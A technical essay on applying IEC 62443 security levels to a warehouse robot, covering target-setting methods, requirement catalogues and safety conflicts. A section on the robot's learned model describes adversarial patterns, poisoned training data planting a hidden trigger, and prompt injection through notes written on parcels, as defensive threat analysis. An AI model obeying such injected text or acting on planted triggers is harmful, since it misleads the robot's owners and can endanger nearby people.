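The update link is the only part with a 4, because an altered update could reach every robot of the same type at every customer. A state is unlikely to spend a year attacking one warehouse, but some of the other customers may interest it a great deal. The link also carries the model, so it needs the same confidentiality level as the onboard computer. Availability is 1 because an update can usually wait a few days.

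These targets depend on two assumptions, which belong in the requirements specification. The first is that the onboard computer cannot change the controller's limits. If a technician found that it could, the computer's integrity target would have to rise to 3. The second is that the robot checks the maker's digital signature on every update and that the maker keeps the signing key safe. Identification on the update link can therefore stay at 3 although integrity is 4, because the robot would reject an altered update delivered with a stolen login. The owner cannot protect the maker's key and can only ask how the maker protects it.

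### Choosing the target from the attacker

Part 3-2 gives no method for turning an assessment into a target level. One method, from a 2015 German railway standard, starts with the attacker and avoids estimating likelihood. Jens Braband of Siemens, a supplier of railway technology, describes it in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*.

If the assessors do not have to expect malicious attacks on a zone, it gets SL 1 under every heading. Otherwise they score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and look up a preliminary level:

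| | Low resources (2) | Medium resources (3) | Extended resources (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how (2) | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| System-specific know-how (3) | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Extended know-how (4) | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

If several types of attacker are possible, the highest level counts. The assessors then ask whether the attacker has to be on site, whether someone could trace and identify the attacker, and whether the attack would do little or no harm to safety. Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

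target = preliminary level − max(on site, traceable, little harm)

The formula takes the maximum instead of the sum, so the level falls by at most one step, even if all three answers are yes.

The criminal group in the example has medium resources and system-specific know-how, which gives a preliminary target of SL 3. The group can reach the robot's controller from abroad, would be hard to trace and could kill someone, so the controller's target stays at SL 3. The same group could attack the fleet server, but the controller's limits would prevent most injuries, so the server's target falls to SL 2.

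Braband then reduces the 78,125 possible vectors to four. He always sets confidentiality and availability to 1, because they have little effect on railway safety. He gives the other five headings the same level, because he considers them too dependent on one another to separate. SL 3 becomes (3,3,3,1,3,3,1) and SL 2 becomes (2,2,2,1,2,2,1).

For the robot's controller, the result is almost the same as the illustrative target. For the fleet server it is much too low, with an availability level of 1 for the one machine whose failure would stop the warehouse. This is because the method was designed to keep trains from colliding, and business losses are covered by other assessments. A warehouse owner using the method would need to add those losses and the theft of the learned model.

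The method relies on a realistic choice of attackers. The railway groups' guideline, which uses the same table, assigns SL 3 to a criminal organisation. It assigns SL 4 to a rival supplier, the same as a state, because the supplier's extended know-how makes up for a smaller budget than a state's. An insider also gets SL 3, but according to the guideline the standard approach does not really apply, since some of the measures in IEC 62443 fail against someone who already has access.

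An international railway standard, IEC 63452, is due to bring these approaches together. DIN's *Railway applications* (2026) lists a German draft from July 2026, with a risk assessment based on IEC 62443. In September 2026, Nugent (2026) still described the standard as emerging in *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde, Global Head of Railway Services*.

### Choosing the target from likelihood and consequence

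The other common method uses a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Many companies already have one for fires and accidents, so managers can compare an attack on the robots with the other risks they pay to reduce.

The guide from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance includes a sample risk matrix with five grades of likelihood and three of severity. Each cell contains a risk rating, from low to high. Assessors find the cell for a threat with no safeguards in place, then work out how far its likelihood must fall for the owner to tolerate the risk. The example assumes that each security level reduces the risk by about a factor of ten.

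Suppose the threat is that someone raises the arm's force limit and the arm kills a worker. A death has the highest severity. If the assessors call the attack "likely", which on the guide's scale means between once in ten years and once in a thousand years, the risk is high. If the owner tolerates no more than a medium-low risk, the likelihood of the attack must be "remote", or less than once in 100,000 years.

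The target level depends on where in the "likely" range the threat falls. If the threat is expected once in ten years, its likelihood has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes four levels. If it is expected once in a thousand years, its likelihood has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes two. A threat rated "likely" can therefore require anything from SL 2 to SL 4. These figures also assume that each level reduces the likelihood by a factor of ten, although the levels were never defined by how many attacks they stop.

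The sample tables show how easily such methods go wrong. On the severity scale, an outage at one site is high if it lasts more than seven days and medium if it lasts less than two, so a four-day outage has no grade. In the matrix, likelihood runs from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), but the likelihood scale runs from 1 ("certain") to 5 ("remote"). Assessors who matched the two by number would rate an almost certain death as a medium-low risk.

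The guide recommends considering uncertainty, at least in words. According to the guide, this is easier when the analysis uses quantities. For the robot, the assessors could record "likely, but possibly only once in a thousand years" and show the owner both resulting targets, because a single coloured cell would hide the difference between them.

### Why ranks cannot be multiplied

An early draft of part 3-2, from 2015, went further and calculated the target with a formula. The assessors ranked likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), then multiplied the two to get the risk R. The target was

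SL-T = min{4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋}

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a likely threat with a moderate impact, R is 4 × 3 = 12. A quarter of that is 3, subtracting 1/4 leaves 2.75, and the target is SL 2.

Braband objected that the ranks show only an order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Letters would show the same order, so multiplying the ranks isn't meaningful.

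This matters in practice because other labels are equally valid. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways of numbering the same five ranks, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The table applies both numberings to two threats to the robots. A day-long stoppage of the fleet has the second-lowest likelihood and the middle impact. An attack that makes the arm kill someone has the lowest likelihood and the highest impact.

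| Calculation | Stopped fleet | Lethal arm | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1 to 5, multiplied | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Stopped fleet |
| Labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, multiplied | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1 × 16 = 16 | Lethal arm |
| Labels 1 to 5, added | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Lethal arm |

An owner who can deal with only one of these threats would choose the stopped fleet under the first calculation and the lethal arm under the second, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. The draft's formula gives both threats a target of SL 1 with the first labels, but the second labels raise the lethal arm's target to SL 3. Dividing by a number other than 4 would change the levels, but with the second labels it could not rank the stopped fleet above the lethal arm.

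Adding the ranks also reverses the order. Addition is a realistic alternative, because the common matrix that Braband reproduces from ISO 27005, a general standard on information-security risk, contains sums. Applying the two standards would thus give opposite answers about which threat matters more.

Better definitions of the ranks would help only partly. Using an example of a similar scoring method, Braband shows that two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. Krisper gives a case, taken from earlier work by Cox and colleagues, in which an American military standard ranks two risks in the wrong order. One vehicle leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard rates the first risk as medium and the second as high, but the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

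Braband also objected that the draft gave no reason for treating a risk of 4 as tolerable, produced one number where the rest of the series uses seven, and turned a level into an amount of risk reduction without explaining how this relates to a type of attacker. The draft also allowed SL 0 for low risks, which he considers senseless for safety systems because they always need protection against mistakes.

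The draft failed its vote and the committee started again. The edition published in 2020 puts its sample matrices in an informative annex, so owners do not have to use them. But the 2021 guide still derives the target from the amount of risk reduction needed, so Braband's point about the missing link to attackers also applies to it.

### Raising one requirement at a time

Krisper and Braband agree that ranks should not be multiplied but draw opposite conclusions. Krisper would abandon risk matrices and estimate real quantities, using ranges to express uncertainty. Braband thinks calculating security risks is very complex and best avoided. In his railway paper, he argues that past data are a poor guide because targeted attacks are not random and one newly discovered flaw can change the risk immediately.

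Krisper's advice works better for consequences than for likelihood. The warehouse owner can estimate what a day's stoppage costs, but has no record of how often anyone attacks a robot's update link. An estimate ranging from once a year to once in 10,000 years would support almost any target level.

Braband's own proposal keeps the matrix but removes the numbers. The assessors start with SL 1 under every heading, assume that those measures are in place and put each threat scenario in a cell. If a scenario is in an unacceptable cell, they identify which kind of protection is missing and raise only its level. In his example, one scenario shows a problem with logins and user rights, so the vector becomes (2,2,1,1,1,1,1). Another shows a problem with integrity, so they raise that level to 2 and, if that is not enough, to 3, giving (2,2,3,1,1,1,1). After each change the assessors check all the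 scenarios again, since a measure against one threat may affect others.

Assessors can also start from an attacker-based target and use the scenarios to check it. The railway method gave the fleet server (2,2,2,1,2,2,1). A scenario in which criminals stop the warehouse for a week would still be unacceptable, so the assessors would raise availability to 3. If the criminals could do the same with an administrator's stolen password, identification and use control would have to rise too. Further checks like these would bring the levels closer to the illustrative target, and each increase would have a recorded reason.

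This makes the result easier to question, but doesn't make it objective. The assessors still have to judge whether raising integrity from 2 to 3 moves a scenario into an acceptable cell, and someone has to decide which cells are acceptable. The railway groups' guideline produces its vector more mechanically, by assigning every threat to one of the seven headings and giving each heading the highest level that any of its threats requires. This is quicker to repeat for many zones, but a single overrated threat can raise the level for the whole heading.

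### Should levels follow the harm instead?

PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* says, without giving a figure, that many corporations define levels by consequences instead of by the attacker, because the official definitions make it difficult to compare cyber risks with other business risks. On the consequence scale, SL 1 means at most a mild inconvenience, SL 2 means that production suffers, SL 3 means that production stops or equipment is damaged, and SL 4 means a risk of death or the destruction of major equipment.

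The main argument for a scale based on possible harm is that a trivial attack can kill. The hackers who broke into American water facilities in 2023 needed only default passwords. If the robot's controller had a default password, someone with no skill or money could override the arm's force limit. A scale based on the attacker would seem to put this attack at SL 2, while one based on possible harm would put it at SL 4.

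Defenders of attacker-based levels can reply that the owner already considers harm when choosing the target. Part 3-2 requires assessors to record the worst consequence of every threat, and its first assessment focuses on consequences. A controller that can kill should therefore get a higher target than one that can only damage a box, even if both face the same attackers.

A higher level is not always the right response to a simple attack. Raising the target to SL 4 adds defences against experts but does nothing to ensure that the installer has changed the default password.

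Critics can answer that in practice the potential harm often has little influence on the target level, and the published methods support them. In the railway method, a low potential for harm can reduce the level by one step, but a high potential cannot raise it. For example, if the assessors expect only attackers with low resources and common know-how, the preliminary level is SL 2, and it stays at SL 2 even if an untraceable remote attack could kill someone.

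The railway groups' guideline gives more weight to consequences, but it has a similar limitation. Each threat gets an initial level based on its impact, reduced by one step if the attacker has to be on site. The guideline then caps the level according to the strongest attacker the assessors consider. A threat with an initial SL 4 drops to SL 2 if they consider only the weakest attackers. In the guide's matrix, a low likelihood has the same effect. A death with the lowest likelihood is only a medium-low risk, so an owner who tolerates such risks would not need to reduce it further.

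The critics are right about this weakness, but replacing the definition creates other problems. The requirements in IEC 62443 are sorted by attacker, and suppliers state their products' capability on that basis. A company might give the fleet server SL 3 because its failure would stop production, and then buy an SL 3 product, which is meant to protect against skilled attackers with moderate resources. That level of protection may be sensible, but the company never decided that a stoppage calls for it. The consequence scale also leaves out confidentiality. Copying the robot's learned model would rate very low on it, because the theft would not stop production, damage equipment or injure anyone.

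It is better to keep the attacker-based levels, grade the harm separately, and use the harm to determine which attackers the owner may leave out. The owner of a robot that can only drop boxes can reasonably exclude a criminal group, because the group would have little to gain. But if a controller can kill, a guess about motives is a weak reason to exclude anyone who has the means. A method from Idaho National Laboratory, which the guide also describes, goes further by having the owner assume that anyone who targets a critical system can and will sabotage it.

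An owner still has to exclude some attackers, or every zone would need SL 4. In the railway groups' guideline, for example, the operator of a small line that is not critical infrastructure might exclude state attackers. The guideline requires the operator to recheck such exclusions periodically or be ready to deal with the excluded attacker within a reasonable time. The warehouse owner should do the same, for example if the site starts handling supplies for a hospital or an army.

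## Turning a level into questions

A target such as SL 3 specifies which attacker to plan for, but not what to build. IEC 62443 therefore lists requirements for each level. According to IEC, the designer compiles the requirements for each zone's target level and checks the design against them. The requirements describe what a system must be able to do, and the engineers choose the method.

Each requirement can therefore serve as a question. For example, if the requirement is to identify individual users, a designer asks how the robot will tell two technicians apart (target level), a buyer asks whether the controller on offer can do so (capability level), and an assessor asks whether the installed robots do so (achieved level).

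### How the list grows

Part 3-3, on whole systems, has 51 base requirements under the seven foundational headings. Some apply from SL 1 and others only from SL 2 or SL 3. As the level rises, requirement enhancements make many of them stricter. At SL 1, for example, the control network may share equipment with the office network if the configuration keeps their traffic apart, but SL 2 requires separate equipment.

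In *IEC62443*, a series of posts on putting the standard into practice, Wypior counts 23 additions to the system requirements at SL 2 and another 30 at SL 3. SL 4 adds about ten. The first row of the table gives round totals because published counts for SL 1 differ slightly.

| What the requirements apply to | SL 1 | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole system (part 3-3), approximately | 40 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
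| All types of component (part 4-2) | 50 | 93 | 116 | 122 |
| One general-purpose computer (part 4-2) | 36 | 62 | 78 | 84 |

The second row contains ISASecure's totals for components. They match the table of levels in ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), but they include some requirements up to four times, because the standard lists them separately for software, embedded devices, general-purpose computers and network devices. The third row covers only the type that applies to the robot's onboard computer, so it is the best guide to the number of questions about that computer.

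All six component requirements that begin at SL 4 apply to that computer:

- It can require two people to approve an action with serious consequences.
- Passwords expire for programs and devices as well as for people.
- Nobody can change its clock without permission.
- It can prove which user took an action, even if the user was a program.
- It can test its own security functions during normal work.
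- It can store its log on a medium that nobody can overwrite.

These measures are sensible, but most help detect or reconstruct an attack. An owner who needs protection against a state will have to add questions that the catalogue lacks.

These counts may soon change, because the draft amendment from CENELEC would delete the separate chapters for the four types of component, revise the table of levels and add a requirement on resetting a component.

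A higher level can also require buying equipment. To bring a sample network from SL 1 to SL 2, Wypior adds a server that issues digital certificates, a backup server, a server that collects event records, an intrusion detection system, an appliance for managing accounts and two more network segments. An owner who raises the target from SL 1 to SL 2 late in a project may therefore have to redesign the network.

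### User authentication from SL 1 to SL 4

The requirement to identify and authenticate human users shows how enhancements build on one another. Authenticating someone means checking that they are who they claim to be. The table applies the system requirement to the robots' maintenance account.

| Level | Requirement | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Authenticate people, if necessary only as members of a group | The night shift shares one password |
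| SL 2 | Identify and authenticate each person individually | Each technician has an account |
| SL 3 | Also require a second kind of proof from anyone connecting through an untrusted network | A technician working from home needs a password and a code from a separate device |
| SL 4 | Require the second kind of proof on every network | The same applies inside the warehouse |

Secondary sources sometimes get these assignments wrong. O'Reilly's *Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, an appendix to a book on industrial security, marks individual identification at only two levels, which would mean it isn't required until SL 3. The standard assigns it to SL 2, and ISA does the same for components. A buyer who relied on the appendix could accept a shared account in a zone that needs SL 2.

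The system and component standards also differ. A component must support a second kind of proof of identity on all its interfaces from SL 3, but a system needs it on all networks only at SL 4. This is probably because a manufacturer cannot know which network a customer will connect the component to. For this requirement, a component with a capability of SL 3 is therefore sufficient for a system with a target of SL 4.

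Another requirement has the opposite mismatch. From SL 2, a system must be able to refuse connections from untrusted networks unless someone with the right role approves them, but network components need this feature only from SL 3. *Why Security Level 2 of Industrial Control System Components?* (Staggs, 2024), presented for ISASecure, does not include it in its itemised list of SL 2 additions. The warehouse owner could therefore buy a gateway certified at SL 2, install it in an SL 2 conduit and still fall short of SL 2. The buyer has to compare the individual requirements as well as the level numbers.

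Programs and devices also need identities, but only from SL 2 upward. At SL 1 a robot may check the technician's password but still obey any program that can reach it over the network. This matters more for a robot than for a machine with an operator at its controls, because nearly all the robot's commands come from the fleet server. At SL 2 the server has to authenticate itself, and at SL 3 it needs a unique identity, so that the robot can tell it from every other server.

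IEC warns that security measures should not cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. However strict the authentication a level requires, anyone standing next to the robot should be able to press its stop button without logging in.

### Questions for the update link and the onboard computer

The next table turns the levels into questions about the robot's update link and onboard computer. Each level also includes the questions to its left. The questions in italics are not in the catalogue.

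| Subject | SL 1 | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may command motion | Do people have to log in before they can move the arm? Does the emergency stop work without a login? | Can the computer tell individual people apart? Does it check that commands really come from the fleet server? | Do people who connect from outside need a second kind of proof? Can a supervisor override the normal permissions? | Must two people approve a dangerous command? *Could one bribed administrator get around that rule?* |
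| How the robot accepts updates | Can staff install an update, and restore the old version if it fails? | Does the computer check who made the software or model, and that nobody has altered it, before installing it? Does it check its software again at start-up? | If a check fails, does someone receive an automatic warning? Does special hardware protect the secret keys? | *Could one person at the maker sign an altered update? Could a customer notice that its update differs from everyone else's?* |
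| Which physical ports are open | Can staff switch off the ports they do not use? | Does the service socket reject a stranger's laptop? Does the case resist opening? | Does the computer monitor the socket and report attempts to open the case? | *If a team took a robot apart in a laboratory, would what it learned open every other robot?* |
| What the robot logs and who reads it | Does the computer record logins and changes to settings, with the time? Can authorised staff read the records? | Can an intruder delete the records? Can staff monitor the robot continuously? *Who looks at the alerts at night?* | Do the records from all robots go to one place? Does someone receive a warning before the storage is full? | Is there a copy that nobody can overwrite? *Does it go back far enough to reveal an intruder who waited a year?* |
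| What happens when the connection fails | Does the robot go into a safe state, even if someone floods it with messages? | When the connection returns, can a stranger take over the old session? | Can staff cut the link to the maker and keep the robots working? If the gateway fails, does it block traffic? | *Could the warehouse run for weeks without the maker's servers? Could it restore a version from before the intrusion?* |

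*Impact of security on safety*, by Karachristou and Clark, lists threats to a robot that works next to people, several of which show why these questions matter. Someone can plug in a USB device that presents itself as a keyboard and types commands. An attacker can replace the robot's start-up software if the robot does not check the software's signature. An intruder can also delete log files to hide an attack, or suppress the alarms that would warn the operator.

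The row on lost connections needs the most care, because the right answer depends on the machine. At every level, IEC 62443 requires a system to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack stops it from operating normally. The outputs can switch off, keep their last good value or take a fixed value. Keeping the last value may suit a valve in a chemical plant, but a robot that kept its last speed would continue driving. A robot that cut the power to its gripper might drop a box on someone.

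*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft covering robots built with the open-source software framework ROS 2, recommends commands that remain safe if the connection drops. A robot ordered to drive to a certain point can stop there, while an order to drive at a certain speed gives it no point at which to stop. Choosing safe commands takes almost no extra work if the designer thinks of it early.

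The target for each heading determines how far to read along its row. The onboard computer has a target of 3 for identification and use control, so the owner should ask the first three sets of questions about commanding motion. Its integrity target is 2, so the questions about updates stop at SL 2. The update link has an integrity target of 4, so its questions about updates continue to the end of the row.

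A row can also fall under more than one heading. The standard puts monitoring of the service socket under use control and reports of attempts to open the case under integrity, and both requirements begin at SL 3. Under its targets, the onboard computer has to monitor the socket but does not have to report attempts to open the case, even though a rival would open the case to copy the learned model.

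The confidentiality heading does not close this gap, because for components at SL 3 it adds only requirements to erase shared memory and verify that data has been erased. To address the threat more directly, Moulard and colleagues recommend encrypting the robot's storage, keeping the key in a protected chip and wiping the storage if someone tampers with the robot. The owner should add questions about these measures to the list, or raise the integrity target.

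The update link's integrity target of 4 has a similar weakness. The only integrity requirements the component standard adds at SL 4 are the self-test during normal work and the log that nobody can overwrite. Neither would stop a state from stealing the maker's signing key or recruiting someone who can use it, which may be the easiest way to send out an altered update. The italicized questions about signing are therefore the most important ones in that cell.

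### How the questions change from level to level

Higher levels add more questions and different kinds of question. At SL 1 the questions are about mistakes, such as what happens if a technician installs the update for another model or unplugs the robot halfway through an update. The people involved will usually report the problem, so the designer mainly needs to make errors hard to make and easy to undo.

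Such mistakes can be serious. Moulard and colleagues score each threat from 1 to 3 on five factors and add up the scores. Accidental misconfiguration gets 15, the maximum, as does an attacker intercepting and altering messages inside the robot. Jamming the robot's long-range radio gets 9. These totals have the weakness that Braband found in adding ranks, but they are still a good reason not to rush through the SL 1 questions. For misconfiguration, the draft recommends that staff be able to reverse any change, that large changes take effect completely or not at all, and that a robot that becomes unavailable return to safe settings by itself.

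SL 2 questions are about known attacks, which use published tools, default passwords and flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed in a newer version. An assessor can list these attacks and test each one. For the update link, the tests would include offering the robot an unsigned file, an altered file and an old version with a known flaw. The last test is easy to overlook, since an old version still has a valid signature.

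At SL 3 there is no such list, because the attacker prepares an attack for this type of system. A criminal group might buy a used robot, find out how it checks updates and look for a mistake in that process. The assessor has to ask what someone could discover by examining the robot on a workbench for several months. This requires knowledge of both robots and security, and the answer for one model may not apply to another.

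SL 4 questions are about long campaigns by large teams. Such a team can try to recruit an employee, break into a supplier and study the robot at the same time, and it can wait for months after one of these attempts succeeds. Because it is unrealistic to expect every defence to hold for that long, the assessor should ask how many defences would have to fail together, how soon someone would notice the first failure, and which systems the owner could still trust afterwards.

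The catalogue only partly reflects these changes. Its SL 2 additions fit the attacker well, since they require components to check the origin of updates and to identify each person. Many of the SL 3 additions are stricter versions of earlier ones and barely cover attacks designed for a specific machine. SL 4 has only a few additions. An owner with a higher target therefore has to supply more of the questions, and the result depends more on who writes them.

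### Questions about the learned model

The onboard computer's learned model introduces threats that the industrial catalogue has no requirements for. An attacker may be able to make the model behave badly without breaking into anything, because it gets its behaviour from examples. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so an attacker usually needs a flaw in the program or permission to change it.

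The first threat is an input designed to mislead the model. For example, an attacker tries many printed patterns until one makes the model locate a box in the wrong place, then sticks that pattern on a real box. IEC 62443 requires systems at every level to validate their inputs by checking properties such as format, length and permitted values. A camera image of the box with the sticker would pass these checks because all of those properties are normal.

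Moulard and colleagues mention attacks through a robot's sensors and give an example of the possible harm. A robot follows an object and drives faster the further away the object seems. A malicious tracking program reports that the object is very far away, and the robot suddenly accelerates towards a person. A legitimate program could report the same false distance if someone fooled the robot's sensors, and checking the program's origin would not help in that case.

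The second threat is poisoned training data, where the attacker adds altered examples to the data the model learns from. For instance, thousands of images might teach it that a box with a strip of green tape is empty floor. The model would handle all other boxes correctly, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal the problem. The maker would then sign the model and send it to the robots, which would all accept it. A valid signature proves that the model comes from the maker and hasn't been changed since it was signed, but not that the training data was sound.

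The third threat, often called prompt injection, applies to models that take instructions in ordinary language. Suppose the next version of the robot can read notes on parcels, such as "fragile" or "this way up". Someone could write on a parcel that the robot should take it to the back door. The note and the warehouse's own instructions both reach the model as text, and the model may not distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read. Access control does not prevent this, because the robot has permission to drive to the back door.

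An owner can still grade these questions by attacker. The following table is an illustration and not part of any standard.

| Threat | SL 1 | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs | Does the robot cope with torn labels, dirt and glare? | Does it cope with misleading patterns that anyone can download and print? | What if someone tests patterns on a robot of the same model? | What if a team has stolen the model and can test millions of patterns on its own computers? |
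| Poisoned training data | Would the maker notice wrongly labelled images? | Can strangers contribute to the data? | Could someone plant examples aimed at this robot's task? | Could an employee or supplier alter the data over several years? |
| Hidden instructions | Could the robot mistake an ordinary note for an order? | Does it resist widely published wordings? | Does it resist wordings that someone developed against this model? | Could hidden instructions open the way for another attack, for example by making the robot reveal a password? |

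Even a good answer in the table may not last, because a new wording or pattern can defeat a model that resisted all the earlier ones. The owner should also ask what the robot could do if an attack succeeded. The controller's limits on speed and force protect people from the worst outcomes, but they do not stop the robot from taking a parcel to the wrong door or leaving a box in an escape route. A rule outside the model could prevent the wrong delivery, for instance by requiring the fleet server to confirm every destination.

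A product's security level does not cover these threats. Staggs lists an industrial server for running AI models, which ISASecure certified at SL 2 in early 2024. A buyer can conclude that the server has the SL 2 features, such as checking the authenticity of its updates. But the certificate does not show whether a sticker can mislead the model running on the server, and it would be the same for a good model and a poisoned one.

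### AI standards with a baseline

AI security standards cover these threats, but the two most relevant ones do not grade protection by attacker. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal. Developers must analyse threats such as poisoned data, but the same provisions apply whether they expect a hobbyist or a state to attack.

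In August 2025, the American standards agency NIST proposed a series of overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different uses of AI, including agents that act on their own. The catalogue has low, moderate and high baselines, and an organisation chooses one according to the harm a breach could do. These baselines are closer to the consequence scale some companies use for industrial systems than to the levels in IEC 62443.

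With a common baseline, small developers do not have to work out who might attack them, and buyers can expect the same minimum from everyone. A baseline is also reasonable while defences against misleading inputs and hidden instructions remain unreliable, since a standard can hardly list the measures that would stop a state if nobody knows them. But a developer who meets a baseline has not shown that a model can withstand any specific attacker, and should not present the result as equivalent to SL 2 or SL 3.

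The robot's owner can combine the two kinds of standard, using the AI standards for subjects missing from the industrial catalogue and the attacker description to decide how hard to test each one. A warehouse that expects an attack by a criminal group should ask the maker whether anyone has tried to mislead the robot's model with patterns designed specifically for it. Evidence that the model resists published patterns would be enough only for the SL 2 question.

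### Errors that a level can cause

Levels make it easier to choose requirements, but they also give people a reason to stop thinking about the ones they left out. The most common result is probably that a designer drops a cheap safeguard because it belongs to a higher level. For example, components must support updates at SL 1 and above, but they must check an update's authenticity only at SL 2 and above. A maker could therefore design a robot to SL 1 that installs any file that looks like an update. Adding the check during development costs little, but adding it to thousands of robots already in use may be impossible.

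According to Staggs, only a third of all ISASecure certificates in March 2024 were at SL 2 or SL 3, although most of the newest ones were. Many certified products may therefore lack the features that begin at SL 2.

The same error can occur within a well-chosen vector. The onboard computer's availability target is SL 1, and checking that its backups are intact is required only from SL 2, so the owner could omit that check. But if an altered update disabled every robot at once, the owner would need the backups, and the check is easy to automate.

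IEC describes the requirements as a minimum set, so the owner can exceed them. As a simple precaution, the owner can check the requirements one level above the target and adopt those that cost little and do not interfere with the work. The target level then determines which safeguards the owner must have, and the owner needs a reason, such as cost or delay, to refuse the others.

The opposite error is to adopt a stricter requirement without considering its side effects. The standard requires a limit on failed logins at SL 1 and above. If that limit applied without exception to the workstation staff use to control the robots, an attacker could lock the staff out by typing wrong passwords. Karachristou and Clark point out that an attacker can also misuse safety features, for example by triggering the emergency stop repeatedly. The assessor should therefore ask what each safeguard would do if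 someone set it off deliberately.

Some stricter requirements may be out of date. SL 3 limits how long people can keep a password, and SL 4 extends the limit to programs and devices. Since 2017, NIST has advised against making people change their passwords on a fixed schedule, because they tend to choose weaker ones. Devices face a different danger, since the fleet server's password could expire overnight and stop every robot. The standard allows exceptions where a requirement would conflict with the system's basic operation, and the owner should use them openly, with a written reason and another safeguard in place.

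A level can also lead people to accept "yes" as a complete answer. The robot may keep excellent records that nobody reads. The catalogue requires that authorised people and tools can read the log, but the product does not come with staff to read it. Especially for the response heading, the owner should ask for the name of the person who receives the alert and what that person may do about it. If the night guard may only leave a message for the morning, an intruder has several hours to work with, even if every item on the list is ticked.

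## Applying the levels to robots

Equipment in a process plant stays in one place, usually behind a fence. A robot moves near people, so anyone who operates it without permission can injure them directly, and many robots work where strangers can touch them. The owner has to allow for both risks when setting a target level, and make sure the security measures do not cause accidents.

### When a security measure is dangerous

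Suppose the warehouse robot's arm has pinned a technician against a shelf. The emergency stop works without a login, but a stopped arm may hold its position, so colleagues still have to free the technician. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, includes a clause on moving a robot without drive power. Requiring a password to release the arm would make tampering harder but delay the rescue.

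Encryption can cause a shorter delay that is harder to notice. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the European standard EN 50742, requires designers to verify that a cryptographic function does not slow a safety function enough to create a hazard. If a robot drives at 2 metres per second and checking a stop command takes an extra tenth of a second, the robot travels another 20 centimetres before it begins to brake. The maker can allow for this with a larger safety distance, but only if someone has measured the delay.

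A robot that receives an altered safety message should usually stop. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a guide for machine builders, a machine must enter a safe state as soon as it detects such an irregularity. An intruder who cannot forge commands may therefore still be able to stop the robots by damaging their messages. This is acceptable in the warehouse because a stoppage costs money, while a false command could kill someone.

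A two-legged humanoid robot is a harder case because it may fall on someone if its motors lose power. Its maker needs a controlled way to lower it to the ground, and has to protect the programs that do this from attackers. Such a robot therefore needs a higher availability target than one that can stop safely by stopping its wheels.

Security and safety also conflict over updates. A security engineer wants to fix a known flaw within days, while a safety engineer wants to test the changed software before it controls an arm near people. IBF Solutions notes that machines often run for 20 years or more and that updates must preserve functional safety during and after installation. An owner may therefore have to run a robot with a known flaw for a few weeks, for example behind a stricter network filter, until the maker finishes testing.

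### Robots within a stranger's reach

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on humanoid security, call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because people in hospitals, factories and public venues can walk up to them. This undermines a common assumption in setting targets, that physical access is hard to get. The German railway method, for example, lowers a target by one step if the attacker has to be on site. That is reasonable for equipment behind a locked door, but not for a robot in a hotel lobby, where any guest can reach it.

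Only staff and invited technicians can reach the robot's service socket in the warehouse, but in the lobby a guest could plug something into it at night while the robot stands alone at its charger. The owner of the lobby robot therefore needs a stronger lock, a higher target for use control, or both. The lobby robot also carries cameras and microphones past people who never agreed to be recorded, so its confidentiality target should reflect their privacy as well as the value of its software.

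ISO 10218-1 does not apply to such a robot. It covers workplaces where the public has no access and the operators are working adults, and it excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. Warehouses are within its scope, so it covers the warehouse robot's arm. It leaves out the hazards of driving when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so the maker needs another standard for those.

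### What the rules require

Four sets of rules matter most for a robot sold in the European Union. Three are final, and none of those requires a particular industrial security level.

| Rule | What it covers | Status | Does it name a security level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Safety of industrial robots, including security where it affects safety | In force as a standard since February 2025 | No |
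| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines, including protection against corruption | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No |
| EN 50742 | How to meet the regulation's rules on corruption | Final draft in voting in October 2026 | Yes, its own levels or selected requirements from SL 1 and SL 2 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products | Reporting duties since September 2026; full application from December 2027 | No |

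The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 added cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". It lists no part of IEC 62443 among the documents a maker has to follow, so a robot can comply without reaching any industrial level. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a member of the committee says makers must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. The standard refers them to a technical specification, IEC TS 63074, which in turn refers to IEC 62443. The member would have preferred more emphasis on IEC 62443 and says work on further guidance continues.

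According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, IEC TS 63074 is meant to identify the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety-related control systems. The specification arranges its countermeasures under the seven foundational requirements. A maker who follows these references therefore has the right headings but still has to choose a level for each.

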